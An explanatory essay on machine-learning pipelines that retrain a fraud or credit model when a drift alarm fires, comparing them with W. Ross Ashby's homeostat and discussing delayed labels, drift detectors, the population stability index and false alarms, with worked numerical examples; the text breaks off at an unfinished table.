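# Machine learning pipelines that retrain on an alarm, seen as ultrastable loops

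## How a pipeline retrains a model when an alarm fires

A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Engineers collect past cases with the correct answers, called labels, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs agree with most of the labels. A bank might train a model on last year's card payments, each labelled "fraudulent" or "genuine". The model is deployed once the bank uses its output to decide which live payments go through. After that, the weights usually stay fixed while the payments keep changing.

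Accuracy tends to fall for that reason, and operators respond by retraining the model on newer data. Many have automated this with a pipeline, a chain of programs that trains a model, tests it and puts it into service. Some pipelines also include a monitor, which computes a quantity called the alarm metric from live data and checks whether it is within an allowed range. When the metric leaves that range, retraining begins, and in some set-ups the new model goes into service without anyone's approval. In the simplest design, the pipeline keeps retraining until the metric is back in range, then stops. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this kind of loop in 1952 and called it ultrastable.

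### Why deployed models decay

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds, using X for the features the model receives about a case and Y for the label. Real concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the same features. In fraud detection, this happens when thieves start testing stolen cards with small purchases at petrol stations, which used to be harmless. Covariate drift is a change in P(X) alone, as when customers start to shop abroad more but a given foreign purchase is no riskier than before. Label shift is a change in P(Y), here the overall frequency of fraud. Any of these can happen overnight or build up over weeks, and some recur with the seasons.

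Faulty data can resemble drift. If a supplier's software starts sending amounts in the wrong currency, the model's inputs change even though the relation it should learn stays the same. Sadeghian and colleagues consider retraining on such data a mistake, because it fits the model to the fault, and they point out that a detector based on error rates may not distinguish the fault from real drift.

In fraud detection, part of the drift is a response to the model itself, because fraudsters look for methods that the current model misses. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls this adversarial drift.

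### Labels that arrive late

Accuracy would be the natural alarm metric, but computing it takes labels, which in many businesses arrive long after the prediction. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports the delay in a working fraud detection system. Only 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most took up to a week or ten days. Cardholders report some frauds weeks later. A dispute can come even later, because the time limit for a fraud dispute is 120 calendar days, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa*. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults.

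Some labels never arrive. If the model blocks a payment, for example, no cardholder will dispute it. Late and missing labels affect accuracy figures differently, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026). An accuracy figure computed from the labels so far is merely out of date when neither the delay nor the choice of which labels arrive depends on the model or the label. If the model's decisions or the label itself affect which labels operators observe, the figure is biased, and waiting for more labels does not remove the bias.

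Sadeghian and colleagues describe an operator with delayed labels as having two clocks. If labels take a time τ to arrive, then at time t accuracy can be measured only up to t − τ, while measures that use only the inputs run up to t. Operators who want an early warning therefore watch substitutes for accuracy, usually the distribution of the inputs or of the model's own predictions. However, *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that before labels arrive, a change in P(Y | X) is detectable only if P(X) changes along with it. Thieves whose purchases look just like ordinary ones would not change the input statistics.

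### One turn of the cycle

DataRobot sells software for building and running models, and its documentation is detailed enough to follow an alarm from start to finish. As each prediction request comes in, the software stores statistics on the features and predictions, then compares them with reference data, a stored sample that represents normal conditions. DataRobot's *Data drift* gives the model's training data as the reference for features, and predictions on held-out data as the reference for predictions. The default alarm metric is the Population Stability Index, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they diverge.

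The default threshold for this index is 0.15. Under the standard rules in DataRobot's *Set up data drift monitoring*, a deployment gets the status "Failing" when at least one high-importance feature exceeds the threshold, and "At Risk" when only less important features do. The deployment's owner can change the thresholds and can also exclude features from the calculation if they are likely to drift anyway, which DataRobot suggests doing to avoid false alarms.

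In DataRobot's *Retraining*, an operator can attach up to five retraining policies to a deployment, each with one trigger: a schedule, a decline in the accuracy status, or a decline in the drift status. DataRobot says the accuracy trigger works best where actual outcomes arrive fast, which rules out much of fraud detection and lending. A policy cannot start again until its current run finishes.

The pipeline then needs new training data. In DataRobot, the operator registers a dataset beforehand, and the retraining policy takes a new snapshot of it. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a general guide to designing such pipelines, places a data check before training. The run should stop for people to investigate if the data is missing features or contains unexpected features or values, but a significant change in the data's statistical properties is a reason to retrain. A fault that leaves the format intact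 and the values plausible would presumably pass this check and be treated as drift.

DataRobot offers several modelling strategies for retraining. The software can reuse the current model's "blueprint" (its sequence of processing steps and its algorithm) with the same settings or newly tuned ones. It can also run the operator's own code, or run Autopilot, which searches over different kinds of model, and use the model that the search recommends. DataRobot recommends Autopilot. The loop can thus change as little as the model's weights or as much as the entire type of model. The old model keeps serving in the meantime. In the simulation in *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), retraining has no effect until both training and deployment are finished, and the stale model keeps making predictions until then.

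A new model should pass an acceptance test before it serves live traffic. In Google Cloud's design, the pipeline scores the new and current models on a test dataset and promotes the new one only if it does better. It also checks that performance is consistent across segments, such as customers in different regions, since a better average can hide worse results for some of them. The new model then goes through a trial on live traffic, either a canary deployment, which sends it a small share of the traffic first, or an A/B test, which splits traffic between the two models.

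Products leave more to the operator at replacement than at any other step. By default, DataRobot installs the new model as a "challenger", which runs beside the current model for comparison. The operator can instead have the software only save the new model, or have it request a replacement as soon as the new model exists. DataRobot considers the last option suitable for frequent, even daily, replacement. The checks in DataRobot's *Replace deployed models* mostly concern compatibility: whether the two models predict the same target, whether the feature types match, and whether the new model needs features that the old one did not. They do not include whether the new model is more accurate than the old one, so an operator who wants that condition has to arrange for it elsewhere.

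The last step is to refresh the reference data. DataRobot measures drift against the deployed model's training data, so a new model brings a new baseline. If its training data include the period of drift, the drift index falls even if the new model predicts no better, because the index compares only distributions. Operators can instead use the history of earlier models, which DataRobot keeps, as a baseline. The experiments in *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) also included this refresh. Every alarm from a distribution-based monitor led to an update of both the classifier and the reference, while alarms from a monitor based on prediction error led to an update of the classifier only.

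Replacing the model can change the monitor in a second way. If an operator has selected by hand which features to track for drift, DataRobot stops tracking any that the replacement model does not support or include. If none of the selected features is still eligible, DataRobot turns feature drift tracking off. It displays a warning before either change.

### How much of this runs without a person

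With a drift trigger, Autopilot and automatic replacement requests, software can handle every step from the alarm to the request to replace the model. People choose the thresholds and write the policy beforehand, and they are notified when the new model exists. Each organisation decides whether someone must approve the replacement. According to DataRobot's *Deployment approval policies*, administrators can require a review of model replacements for all deployments or only for those above a certain importance. They can also set an automatic action if nobody does the review, such as cancelling the replacement after seven days.

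Such documentation shows what operators can do, but not how many do it. AWS's *MLPERF06-BP04 Monitor, detect, and handle model performance degradation* advises customers of Amazon's cloud service to build an automated pipeline that retrains the model when it detects degradation, then to compare the old and new models in an A/B test before fully replacing the old one. Sadeghian and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners say it is routine to call in a human or return to the previous model. The fully automatic loop is best seen as one end of a range. It is available as a setting in commercial software, but is not the default in DataRobot's.

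The main alternative is retraining on a schedule, which Dasari calls the de facto industrial standard. A scheduled pipeline trains a new model every night or every month, regardless of the monitor's readings. Each model is up for replacement when its term ends, whereas a pipeline that retrains on an alarm keeps a model for as long as the metric stays in range, regardless of anything else about the model. Which policy gives better accuracy is an empirical question, covered in a later section.

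### A fast loop and a slow one

Two feedback loops run at once in such a system, at very different speeds. In the fast loop, a payment arrives, the model scores it, and the payment goes through or fails. Nguyen and colleagues put the time available for this at about a hundred milliseconds. Customers and thieves then react. A thief whose payment succeeds often makes several more soon after, and one whose payment fails may try something different.

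The slow loop connects the monitor to the model. Labels accumulate over days, the metric crosses its threshold, training and deployment take hours or days more, and then a new model replaces the old one in the fast loop. At 100,000 payments a day and a label delay of ten days, the pipeline makes a million decisions before the monitor has most of the labels for the first day. The fast loop processes the details of every payment, but the slow loop's trigger depends only on whether one summary figure is within its range.

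### A worked example

The fraud model below is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. It screens 100,000 card payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent. This 0.5% fraud rate is far higher than the real one, which was about 0.015% of card payments by number in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). The alarm metric is the number of missed frauds per 10,000 approved payments, and the alarm fires when it exceeds 10.

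| Per day | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fraudulent payments | 500 | 500 |
| Payments the model blocks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds among the blocked payments | 450 | 350 |
| Genuine payments among the blocked payments | 550 | 650 |
| Approved payments | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Frauds among the approved payments (missed) | 50 | 150 |
| Missed frauds per 10,000 approved | 5.1 | 15.2 |

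At first the model catches 450 of the 500 frauds and misses 50. It approves 99,000 payments in total, so the rate of missed fraud is 5.1 per 10,000 approved payments. Then thieves change their methods. The model still blocks 1,000 payments a day, but only 350 of them are fraudulent. It now misses 150 frauds, which raises the rate to 15.2 per 10,000 and triggers the alarm.

These rates assume that every missed fraud is already known. With delayed labels, the alarm would fire later. Suppose missed frauds came to light at the pace Nguyen and colleagues found for compromised cards, with 30% known after a day. The comparison is rough, since they counted cards and not payments. A day after the change, the monitor would have recorded 45 of the 150 missed frauds and would compute a rate of 4.5, lower than the true rate before the drift. The computed rate passes 10 only once 100 of the 150 are known.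 Until then, the alarm does not fire, and the model misses an extra hundred frauds a day.

Eventually the alarm does fire, and the pipeline collects new data, retrains the model, runs the acceptance test and replaces the old model. Suppose the rate then settles at 8.1. A model that catches 420 frauds while blocking 1,000 payments would produce that rate and restore most of the bank's old protection. But the monitor computes only the rate, and the pipeline would keep any other model that brought it below 10, so the end of the alarm doesn't show that the protection has been restored.

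## Ashby's ultrastable system and how it matches a retraining pipeline

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby tried to explain how animals learn. His recurring example is a kitten that meets an open fire for the first time. It may paw at the fire as if at a mouse, or walk up to it and get burned. Later it sits where it is warm but safe, and moves back if the fire flares up. Ashby wanted to know what kind of mechanism could make this change by itself, without a designer building in the right distance.

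Essential variables are quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive, such as body temperature or blood sugar, and behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits. Any system has variables, which change from moment to moment, and parameters, which stay fixed while the variables change. In a pendulum, the angle and speed are variables and the length of the string is a parameter. The parameters determine the paths that the variables would follow from every possible starting point, which Ashby called the field. A lasting change of behaviour therefore requires a change in some parameter. Ashby had to explain why the parameters should change to values that keep the animal alive.

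### The homeostat

Ashby built a machine called the homeostat to test his answer, and completed it in March 1948, according to Steve Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*. It had four identical units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit put out an electric current in proportion to how far its magnet had swung from the centre. This current went to coils in the other three units and pushed their magnets, so every magnet affected every other. Depending on the strengths and directions of these connections, the magnets either settled at the centre and returned there after a push, or swung away to the side because any small movement grew as it went round the circuit.

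The connections ran through a 25-position stepping switch in each unit. Ashby took the electrical values at these positions from a published table of random numbers, so he did not favour any of them. The four switches together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A relay moved a unit's switch on by one position only when that unit's magnet had swung about 45 degrees from the centre. If the magnet was still there two or three seconds later, the switch moved again.

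In Ashby's simplest recorded run, a single unit fed its current back into itself. The operator reversed the polarity of the connection, so that the current pushed the magnet outwards. The magnet passed the limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. The operator reversed the polarity again, and this time three settings failed before the fourth held. In a run with two units, the operator reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and the machine settled with the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 also reversed, which cancelled the change. The switch moved until the magnets no longer reached the limit, and no part of the machine detected what the operator had done.

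### The principle of ultrastability

A critical state, such as the 45-degree deviation, is one that triggers a change of parameters. If the present field leads the variables to a critical state, a parameter changes and a new field takes over. This repeats until a field does not lead to a critical state. Ashby called such a field terminal. He stated the principle of ultrastability as a rule of selection, in which the system rejects fields that lead to a critical state and retains those that do not.

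The principle is almost true by definition. It specifies when the changes stop, and it guarantees only that the variables do not reach a critical state in the field where they stop. Any other good or bad properties of that field must have another cause.

Ashby revised the wording for the second edition (1960), quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, where he described two feedbacks. One runs continuously between the organism and its environment. The other is intermittent and much slower, and changes the organism's parameters when, and only when, certain variables pass outside given limits. These correspond to the fast and slow loops of the fraud system. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a machine learning paper about networks that store patterns, also describes Ashby's system as a fast loop that adapts within a configuration and a slow loop that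 changes the configuration when the fast one fails.

Ashby used an aircraft to show what the slow loop adds. An automatic pilot keeps a plane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged flaps on the wings, against any roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot responds to a small roll by increasing it until the plane crashes. A homeostat would also increase the roll at first. Once the roll reached a critical state, its switches would start to move, and at the first suitable setting it would bring the plane back to level. From then on it would correct rolls as a correctly connected autopilot does.

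A model without retraining is like the autopilot. If the relation between purchases and fraud reverses, the model keeps blocking the wrong payments. Ashby also pointed out that an ultrastable system needs little specification. To stabilise an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables, a designer must set at least a thousand parameters correctly, whereas Ashby counted about six items in the specification of an ultrastable system of any size.

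### The glass fibre

After finishing the homeostat, Ashby tested it with complications that nobody had thought of while building it. In one test, he took three units that were stable together and joined two of their magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could move only as a pair. This made the system unstable. The switches moved until they reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and the magnets again returned to rest after a push. When the operator removed the fibre, the system became unstable because the new settings had depended on it.

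Nobody had specified the fibre as something to adapt to. Ashby considered the result inevitable, because a terminal field is stable in conjunction with whatever conditions happen to hold, usual or not. He counted this as a strength because it could explain why a monkey still moved its eyes together after a surgeon had crossed two of the muscles of one eyeball.

In a pipeline it's less clearly a strength. Suppose the software of the supplier from the previous section sends amounts in the wrong currency for a month. The missed-fraud rate rises, the alarm fires, and the retrained model learns to work with the wrong amounts, so the alarm stops. When the supplier corrects the software, the model misreads every affected payment. The missed-fraud rate will presumably rise again and trigger another retraining, so the loop isn't stuck. But during the month of the fault, the alarm metric could be the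 same whether the model had adapted to the payments or to the fault.

### Fields that are terminal but unstable

Ashby wrote that if the critical states surround a region, the system selects fields that are stable within it. He added that this is not strictly true, because one can devise fields "of bizarre type" that are unstable yet terminal.

The gap comes from Ashby's definition of stability. A field is stable within a region only if every path that starts there stays there, but the relay responds only to the path the magnets take. A field can therefore contain runaway paths and still be terminal, as long as the magnets never get onto one. The equivalent in the fraud example would be a model that is useless on a type of purchase that thieves are not using this month. Ashby later listed other bizarre features of terminal fields, among them cycles and resting states close to the edge of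 the region. He expected small random disturbances to remove most such fields in practice.

A configuration can also be stable and still not be what its builder wanted. Battle built a small robot with two motors and four light sensors, controlled by a two-unit software homeostat. The main essential variable was the light reaching the robot from a single lamp. Every three seconds the program checked whether the essential variables were within bounds, and if not, it drew new random connections. Battle counted a configuration as stable if it survived 20 checks (one minute).

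The robot found many stable configurations, and in many of them it spun on the spot. Battle called these degenerate, and remarked that staying still is often the easiest way to keep the light constant. He was more interested in behaviour that looked like goal-seeking, which appeared in one configuration where the robot drove backwards around the lamp, completing an orbit in about 6.7 seconds. The check did not favour the orbit over the spin, since both kept the light in range. Battle gives no count of the degenerate configurations, so the result shows that they turn up readily in one small machine, but not how common they are elsewhere.

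### The parts side by side

| Ashby's term | In the homeostat | In the fraud pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Main variables | Positions of the four magnets | Payments, model scores, and what customers and thieves do next |
| Essential variable | How far the magnets are from the centre | Fraud losses, for which the alarm metric stands in |
| Critical state | A deviation of about 45 degrees | The alarm threshold of 10 missed frauds per 10,000 approved payments |
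| What responds to a critical state | A relay | The monitor and the retraining policy |
| Parameters that change in steps | Positions of the four switches | The configuration: weights, settings, decision thresholds |
| One trial | Two or three seconds at one setting | One retraining, plus the wait for labels |
| Terminal field | A field in which no magnet reaches 45 degrees | A terminal configuration, under which the alarm stays quiet |

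The essential variable is the part of the comparison that fits least well. In the homeostat, the quantity that should stay in range is also the quantity that closes the relay. In the pipeline, the bank cares about its losses, but the monitor computes a rate that may not track them. In his university lecture slides *Adaptive Systems*, Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006) raises a difficulty in Ashby's account. He asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without killing the organism, and in what sense it was essential if the organism survives. Part of Ashby's answer was to put the critical states inside the lethal limits, so that the system changes before the damage is fatal. Banks set alarm thresholds on much the same principle, but a bank can survive months of a bad fraud model, so it has no natural limit to guide where it sets the threshold.

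The homeostat has no equivalent of an acceptance test. Each new switch position takes effect at once on the real magnets, and a bad one can be discovered only by letting it fail. The relay closes at the same deviation for every switch position. In DataRobot's software, by contrast, each new model brings new reference data, so retraining changes part of the alarm. Ashby did consider systems whose critical states move, but as a way to change the system's goal.

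The length of a trial matters in both cases. Ashby noted that an ultrastable system needs a suitable delay between trials. Trials that are too short end before success can show, and trials that are too long can let a wrong setting do serious damage. With delayed labels, however, failure is what takes time to show. If the bank judged a new fraud model after a single day, even one as poor as the model it replaced would look like a success.

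### Retraining is not a blind draw

The biggest difference is where new configurations come from. Ashby defined trial and error as a process in which each trial is merely different from the one before, and no better. The homeostat matches this definition because its settings came from a table of random numbers. A training procedure, however, fits the model's weights to recent cases with known answers. If those cases include the new fraud, the model can learn from them.

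In the index to his journal, Ashby (1953, *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*) noted that the cortex can benefit from constraint in the environment, and that without it the cortex can do no better than search at random. Retraining benefits from this kind of constraint, since next month's fraud will mostly resemble last month's. *Mortal Computation* (2023), a long survey of machines modelled on living things, describes an extension of the homeostat that remembers past successful trials. This memory biased the search towards similar settings and made it converge faster.

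The principle of ultrastability still applies despite this difference, because it does not depend on where new fields come from. But guidance changes which configurations the loop can select from. If training nearly always produces a model that does what the operators want, the loop will rarely have a bad one to keep. Flawed training data can have the opposite effect. If labels are missing for every payment that the old model blocked, each new model learns from the same incomplete record, so retraining again may repeat the same mistake, whereas a random draw would at least have produced something different.

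### How long the search takes

Ashby's calculations show why blind search could not work in a large system. If each new field has a one in ten chance of being stable in any given environment, and these chances are independent, the chance that one field is stable in N environments is 1 in 10ᴺ. The average search time therefore grows as 10ᴺ. If the search takes one second for one environment, it takes 100 seconds for three and about 3.2 billion centuries for twenty. Ashby concluded that brains do not adapt this way.

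Ashby compared three arrangements of a system of N variables, each with a probability p of becoming stable in any second. If all of them must become stable in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds. If they can stabilize one after another, it is N/p seconds. If each stabilizes independently, it is on the order of 1/p seconds. For a thousand variables and p = 1/2, the simultaneous case takes about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries, the sequence takes 2,000 seconds (33 minutes), and the independent case takes a few seconds. (The book gives 8 minutes and half a second for the last two, which do not follow from its formulas. Waiting for the slowest of a thousand independent variables would take about 11 seconds.) So a system of separate parts, each with its own critical states and switches, can adapt quickly where a fully connected one never would.

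A bank with customers in twenty countries could apply this result by giving each country its own model and alarm. Each model would then miss much of what the others learn. Ashby saw the same drawback in independent parts, which adapt fast but cannot represent a system whose parts interact.

Most retraining loops would presumably never finish if they chose models at random, so much of their speed comes from using data to guide the search. But a pipeline with one model and one alarm metric is also faster for a less welcome reason, because it has fewer conditions to meet. Ashby's search was slow because the field had to be stable in all N environments at once. If the monitor computes one missed-fraud rate for all twenty countries, the model has to satisfy only one condition, so it can do badly in three countries and still be terminal.

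The homeostat also kept no memory of earlier adaptations. When Ashby adapted it to one environment, then to another, and then returned it to the first, it had to start again and showed no tendency to adapt faster than before. A pipeline that stores its old models can go back to last December's model when the December pattern of fraud returns, provided a person or a program tries it.

### Operators inside and outside the loop

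People can stop a pipeline, restore an earlier model or rewrite the retraining policy. Ashby's analysis of training, where a person also intervenes, applies well here, even though his theory assumes no outside intervention and so seems to exclude such people.

Ashby joined three units of the homeostat together and acted as the trainer. If a downward push on magnet 1 did not make magnet 2 move the opposite way, he punished the machine by forcing magnet 3 past its critical state. The machine gave the forbidden response twice, and its switches moved each time he punished it. On the third test it responded as he wanted, and it continued to do so. Ashby argued that a trainer who follows fixed rules is a working part of the system, and that an apparatus or an obedient assistant who knew nothing about the experiment could take his place.

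The same distinction applies to the employee who approves a model replacement. If the employee approves whenever the alarm metric is back in range, the approval adds a step to the loop but no further selection. Information that the monitor lacks can affect which model stays if the employee reads a sample of the approved payments or asks the fraud team whether the new model's decisions make sense. To tell whether the loop is ultrastable in Ashby's sense, one therefore has to know what the employee checks, not only that the employee signs off on each replacement.

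### Whether the loop seeks a goal

Ashby spoke freely of goals and thought the wording mattered little. When a pendulum is pulled to the right, a force moves it back to the left, and he suggested that a medieval scientist would have said the pendulum seeks the centre. He described thermostats and searchlights as goal-seeking, and wrote that the homeostat sought central positions. He thought that when a stable system returns to rest despite obstacles, an observer could reasonably attribute this to physical law alone or credit the system with "a rudimentary skill".

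Later writers differ on how Ashby's work relates to purpose. In Di Paolo's reading, Ashby views the organism primarily as a purposeless machine, so purposeful behaviour has to be explained rather than assumed. *Mortal Computation* notes that the parts of the homeostat that do the selecting have no understanding. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026), by contrast, argues that ultrastable systems reorganise to preserve internal norms, which brings Ashby close to enactivism and its idea of intrinsic purpose. Enactivism ties the mind to the living body's activity in its environment. The argument about internal norms is hard to extend to a retraining pipeline, where the norm is a threshold that a bank employee set to 10 and can change at any time.

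*Selection vs Control*, by the agent theorist Abram Demski, offers a more useful vocabulary. It splits what people call optimisation into two clusters. A selection process tries options from a set, gets feedback on each, and outputs the best one found; only the final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets a single path through the world, and every decision along the way matters. The simplest selection process is a filter that accepts some elements and rejects others. Demski considers a single filter weak because it works only once, and cites natural selection as an example of how powerful repeated selection can become.

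The ultrastable loop has features of both selection and control. Trying one configuration after another looks like selection, but trying each on the live system, where failures do real harm, looks like control. Demski suspects that the distinction sorts kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. The comparison with natural selection also has limits. Evolution builds on its earlier successes because survivors pass on most of their traits. The homeostat applies its filter repeatedly, but each draw is independent of the previous one, so repetition gets it only to the first setting that passes.

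*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by Andrew Critch, describes processes that tend to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. In his example, a group walking to a restaurant still arrives even though the people at the front change and one member may wander off and rejoin. Critch argues that if such a process is robust, a control loop probably keeps it on track, and that the loop need not be located in any one agent. He doesn't call the processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who still want to call them agents, he offers an informal test, which is whether the process tends to keep functioning if you interfere with one of the agents that carry it out.

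A retraining pipeline would do fairly well on a version of this test. If a new engineer takes over its maintenance, or a different training algorithm is used, it will still tend to bring the alarm metric back into range. Ashby had made a similar point, that stability belongs to the whole system and to none of its parts. But Critch's main examples are invented stories about automated companies, which illustrate the idea more than they test it. Moreover, the homeostat recovers from interference by drawing settings at random. Robustness to interference can therefore distinguish an ultrastable system from the reversed autopilot, but not a seeker from a filter.

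Engineers could test whether the alarm steers the search or only filters its results. They would run the training procedure many times with the monitor disconnected and count the fraction q of the resulting models that would have kept the alarm quiet. If the loop only filters, it draws from this same population, and if the draws are independent it will need 1/q retrainings on average, or five when q is one in five. The models it keeps will resemble the passing models from the disconnected runs. If the loop regularly needs only two retrainings, or if its candidates pass more often with each round, the alarm is steering the search. Both sets of runs would have to use the same data, because new labels that arrive between rounds can raise the pass rate without any steering.

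By this measure the homeostat is a filter, and its failure to adapt faster the second time confirms this. The version that stores past successes is at least partly a seeker. A pipeline that only retrains on recent data is a filter with respect to the alarm, even though its training is a directed search for low error. A pipeline that also tunes its settings or decision thresholds until the alarm metric improves is a seeker.

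For a bank, the difference affects how often the loop ends up with a model that quiets the alarm for the wrong reason. If one in a thousand passing models does this, a loop that uses the alarm only as a filter will keep such a model about once in a thousand times. A loop that uses the alarm to steer its search could end up with one much more often, if those models are easier to find than ones that lower the reading for the right reason.

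## What the alarm measures and what it leaves out

How easily a model can stop the alarm for the wrong reason depends on what the alarm metric measures. Most alarm metrics measure the model's errors, a shift in its inputs, or a shift in its scores or confidence. Of these, only errors can't be measured until labels arrive.

### Errors

Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed the Drift Detection Method, which compares a model's error rate with the lowest it has reached so far. Each time a labelled case arrives, the method updates pᵢ, the fraction of the first i predictions that were wrong, and its standard deviation:

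sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

The standard deviation is roughly how far pᵢ would stray by chance, and it shrinks as cases accumulate. The method stores pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ, the values at the point where pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and has two alarm levels:

- warning: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ
- drift: pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ

When the error reaches the drift level, Gama and colleagues' method trains a new model using only the cases since the warning. If the error falls before reaching that level, the method treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. According to the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), this was the first detector with separate warning and drift levels, and detectors based on error rates are now the largest group.

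The fraud model from the earlier example made 600 errors a day before the drift (50 missed frauds and 550 blocked genuine payments) and 800 a day afterwards. Suppose the count starts one day before the drift and every label arrives at once. Then pₘᵢₙ is 0.006, sₘᵢₙ is about 0.00024, and the drift level is about 0.0067. The alarm fires about 35,000 payments into the second day. If the count had started 100 days before the drift, the alarm would fire about 250,000 payments, or two and a half days, after the drift, because the many earlier payments would keep the average error rate low for longer. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a later variant, the Reactive Drift Detection Method, which keeps the same two levels but discards old cases.

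Gama and colleagues tested their method on eight artificial datasets with three learning algorithms. The gains were large for neural networks, whose final error on one dataset fell from 35.1% to 0.2%. The simplest algorithm, a perceptron, gained little and did slightly worse on three of the eight. On real data from an Australian electricity market, the method predicted the last day's price changes with an error of 10.4%, compared with 18.7% for a model trained on all the past data. The method raised no alarm on a census dataset from a single point in time, where there should have been no drift. This is encouraging evidence about false alarms, but it comes from only one dataset.

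The method also combines both types of error into one rate. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) points out that the method misses real drift when the sum of the two types stays the same. If missed frauds rose from 50 to 150 a day while blocked genuine payments fell from 550 to 450, the total would still be 600 and the bank would get no alarm.

### Shifts in the inputs

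While banks wait to learn which customers default, they check whether current applicants still resemble the ones on whom they built the model. The most widely used measure for this is the population stability index, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. To compute it, a bank sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares a, the share of customers now in each bin, with e, the share in the reference data:

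PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

If a feature with two bins moves from 50/50 to 70/30, the first bin contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4) = 0.067 and the second contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6) = 0.102, for a total of 0.17. No bin can contribute a negative amount, so shifts in different bins never cancel out.

The threshold for acting on a stability index is a matter of convention. An index of 0.17 exceeds DataRobot's default threshold of 0.15, but by the usual rule of thumb in credit scoring it is only a small change, because substantial changes start at 0.25 and small ones at 0.1. Du Pisanie and colleagues object that this rule ignores the sample size and the number of bins. Ordinary significance tests do account for sample size, but in large samples they can flag very small changes. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects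 stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although they believe most practitioners would consider the change trivial. The stability index for the same change is 0.0001.

Chance also affects whether the alarm goes off when a change is near the threshold. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), a simulated change had an average index just over 0.25, but the index was below 0.25 in 27.5% of the samples, so a bank with that cut-off would have missed the change in those cases.

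Even an accurate index does not show whether the change matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that enters the market and runs a credit check on everyone. Every customer then has one more enquiry on file, so the model rates them all as riskier, though their actual risk has not changed. The index cannot distinguish this from the arrival of riskier customers. It also leaves out anything outside the model's features, such as how well a sales agent handles a call.

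### Shifts in scores and confidence

Operators can apply the same index to the model's output. Lenders often group customers by predicted probability of default, and du Pisanie and colleagues note that the index works on these groups as on any feature. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) lists two software packages that analyze the stability of the final score. Operators can also track the model's confidence, meaning how close its scores are to a definite yes or no. If many more payments than usual get middling scores, the model is probably receiving something unfamiliar.

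Scores are useful to monitor because features the model barely uses have little effect on them, but shifts in different features can offset each other. If one change in the customers raises the predicted risk and another lowers it, the average prediction may not change. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that an analyst who watches only the average would then wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

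The fraud example includes a worse case, because the model blocked 1,000 of 100,000 payments both before and after the thieves changed their methods. With two bins, "blocked" and "approved", the index on the model's decisions would be exactly zero, even though missed frauds had tripled. Finer bins might show a change, but it would be small if the model confidently scored the new type of fraud as safe.

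### False alarms

Watching more quantities makes it more likely that one of them will go out of range by chance. Suppose a bank tests 20 features once a week, and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If the tests are independent, the chance that none of them raises an alarm is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The bank gets a false alarm in the other 18% of weeks, about nine a year. If the features tend to move together, as income and loan size might, the false alarms will bunch into fewer weeks. The bank could cut the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.05%, which would reduce the total to about one every two years, but then a real change would have to be larger to trigger the alarm.

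*Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (2021) says that false alarms waste resources and lead to incorrect adaptation of the model. Incorrect adaptation is the more serious problem in a fully automatic pipeline, where a false alarm can replace a working model. The equivalent fault in a homeostat would be a relay that sometimes closed while the magnets were resting at the centre.

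One remedy is to act only when the inputs have shifted and the model has also become less reliable. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested such a rule on 1,347,681 loans issued between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a model on the loans from before 2010 and evaluated it on each of the next nine years.

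Their drift score averages two measures of distributional change, one for numeric features and one for categories. They measure reliability in two ways. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the gap between predicted and actual default rates. The rule responds differently at three levels of drift:

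- Low drift: do nothing.
- Moderate drift: recalibrate, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing the ranking, but only if the calibration error is too high.
- Severe drift: retrain in any case, and also recalibrate if either reliability measure has failed.

| | Never update | Retrain every year | Drift rule |
|---|---|---|---|
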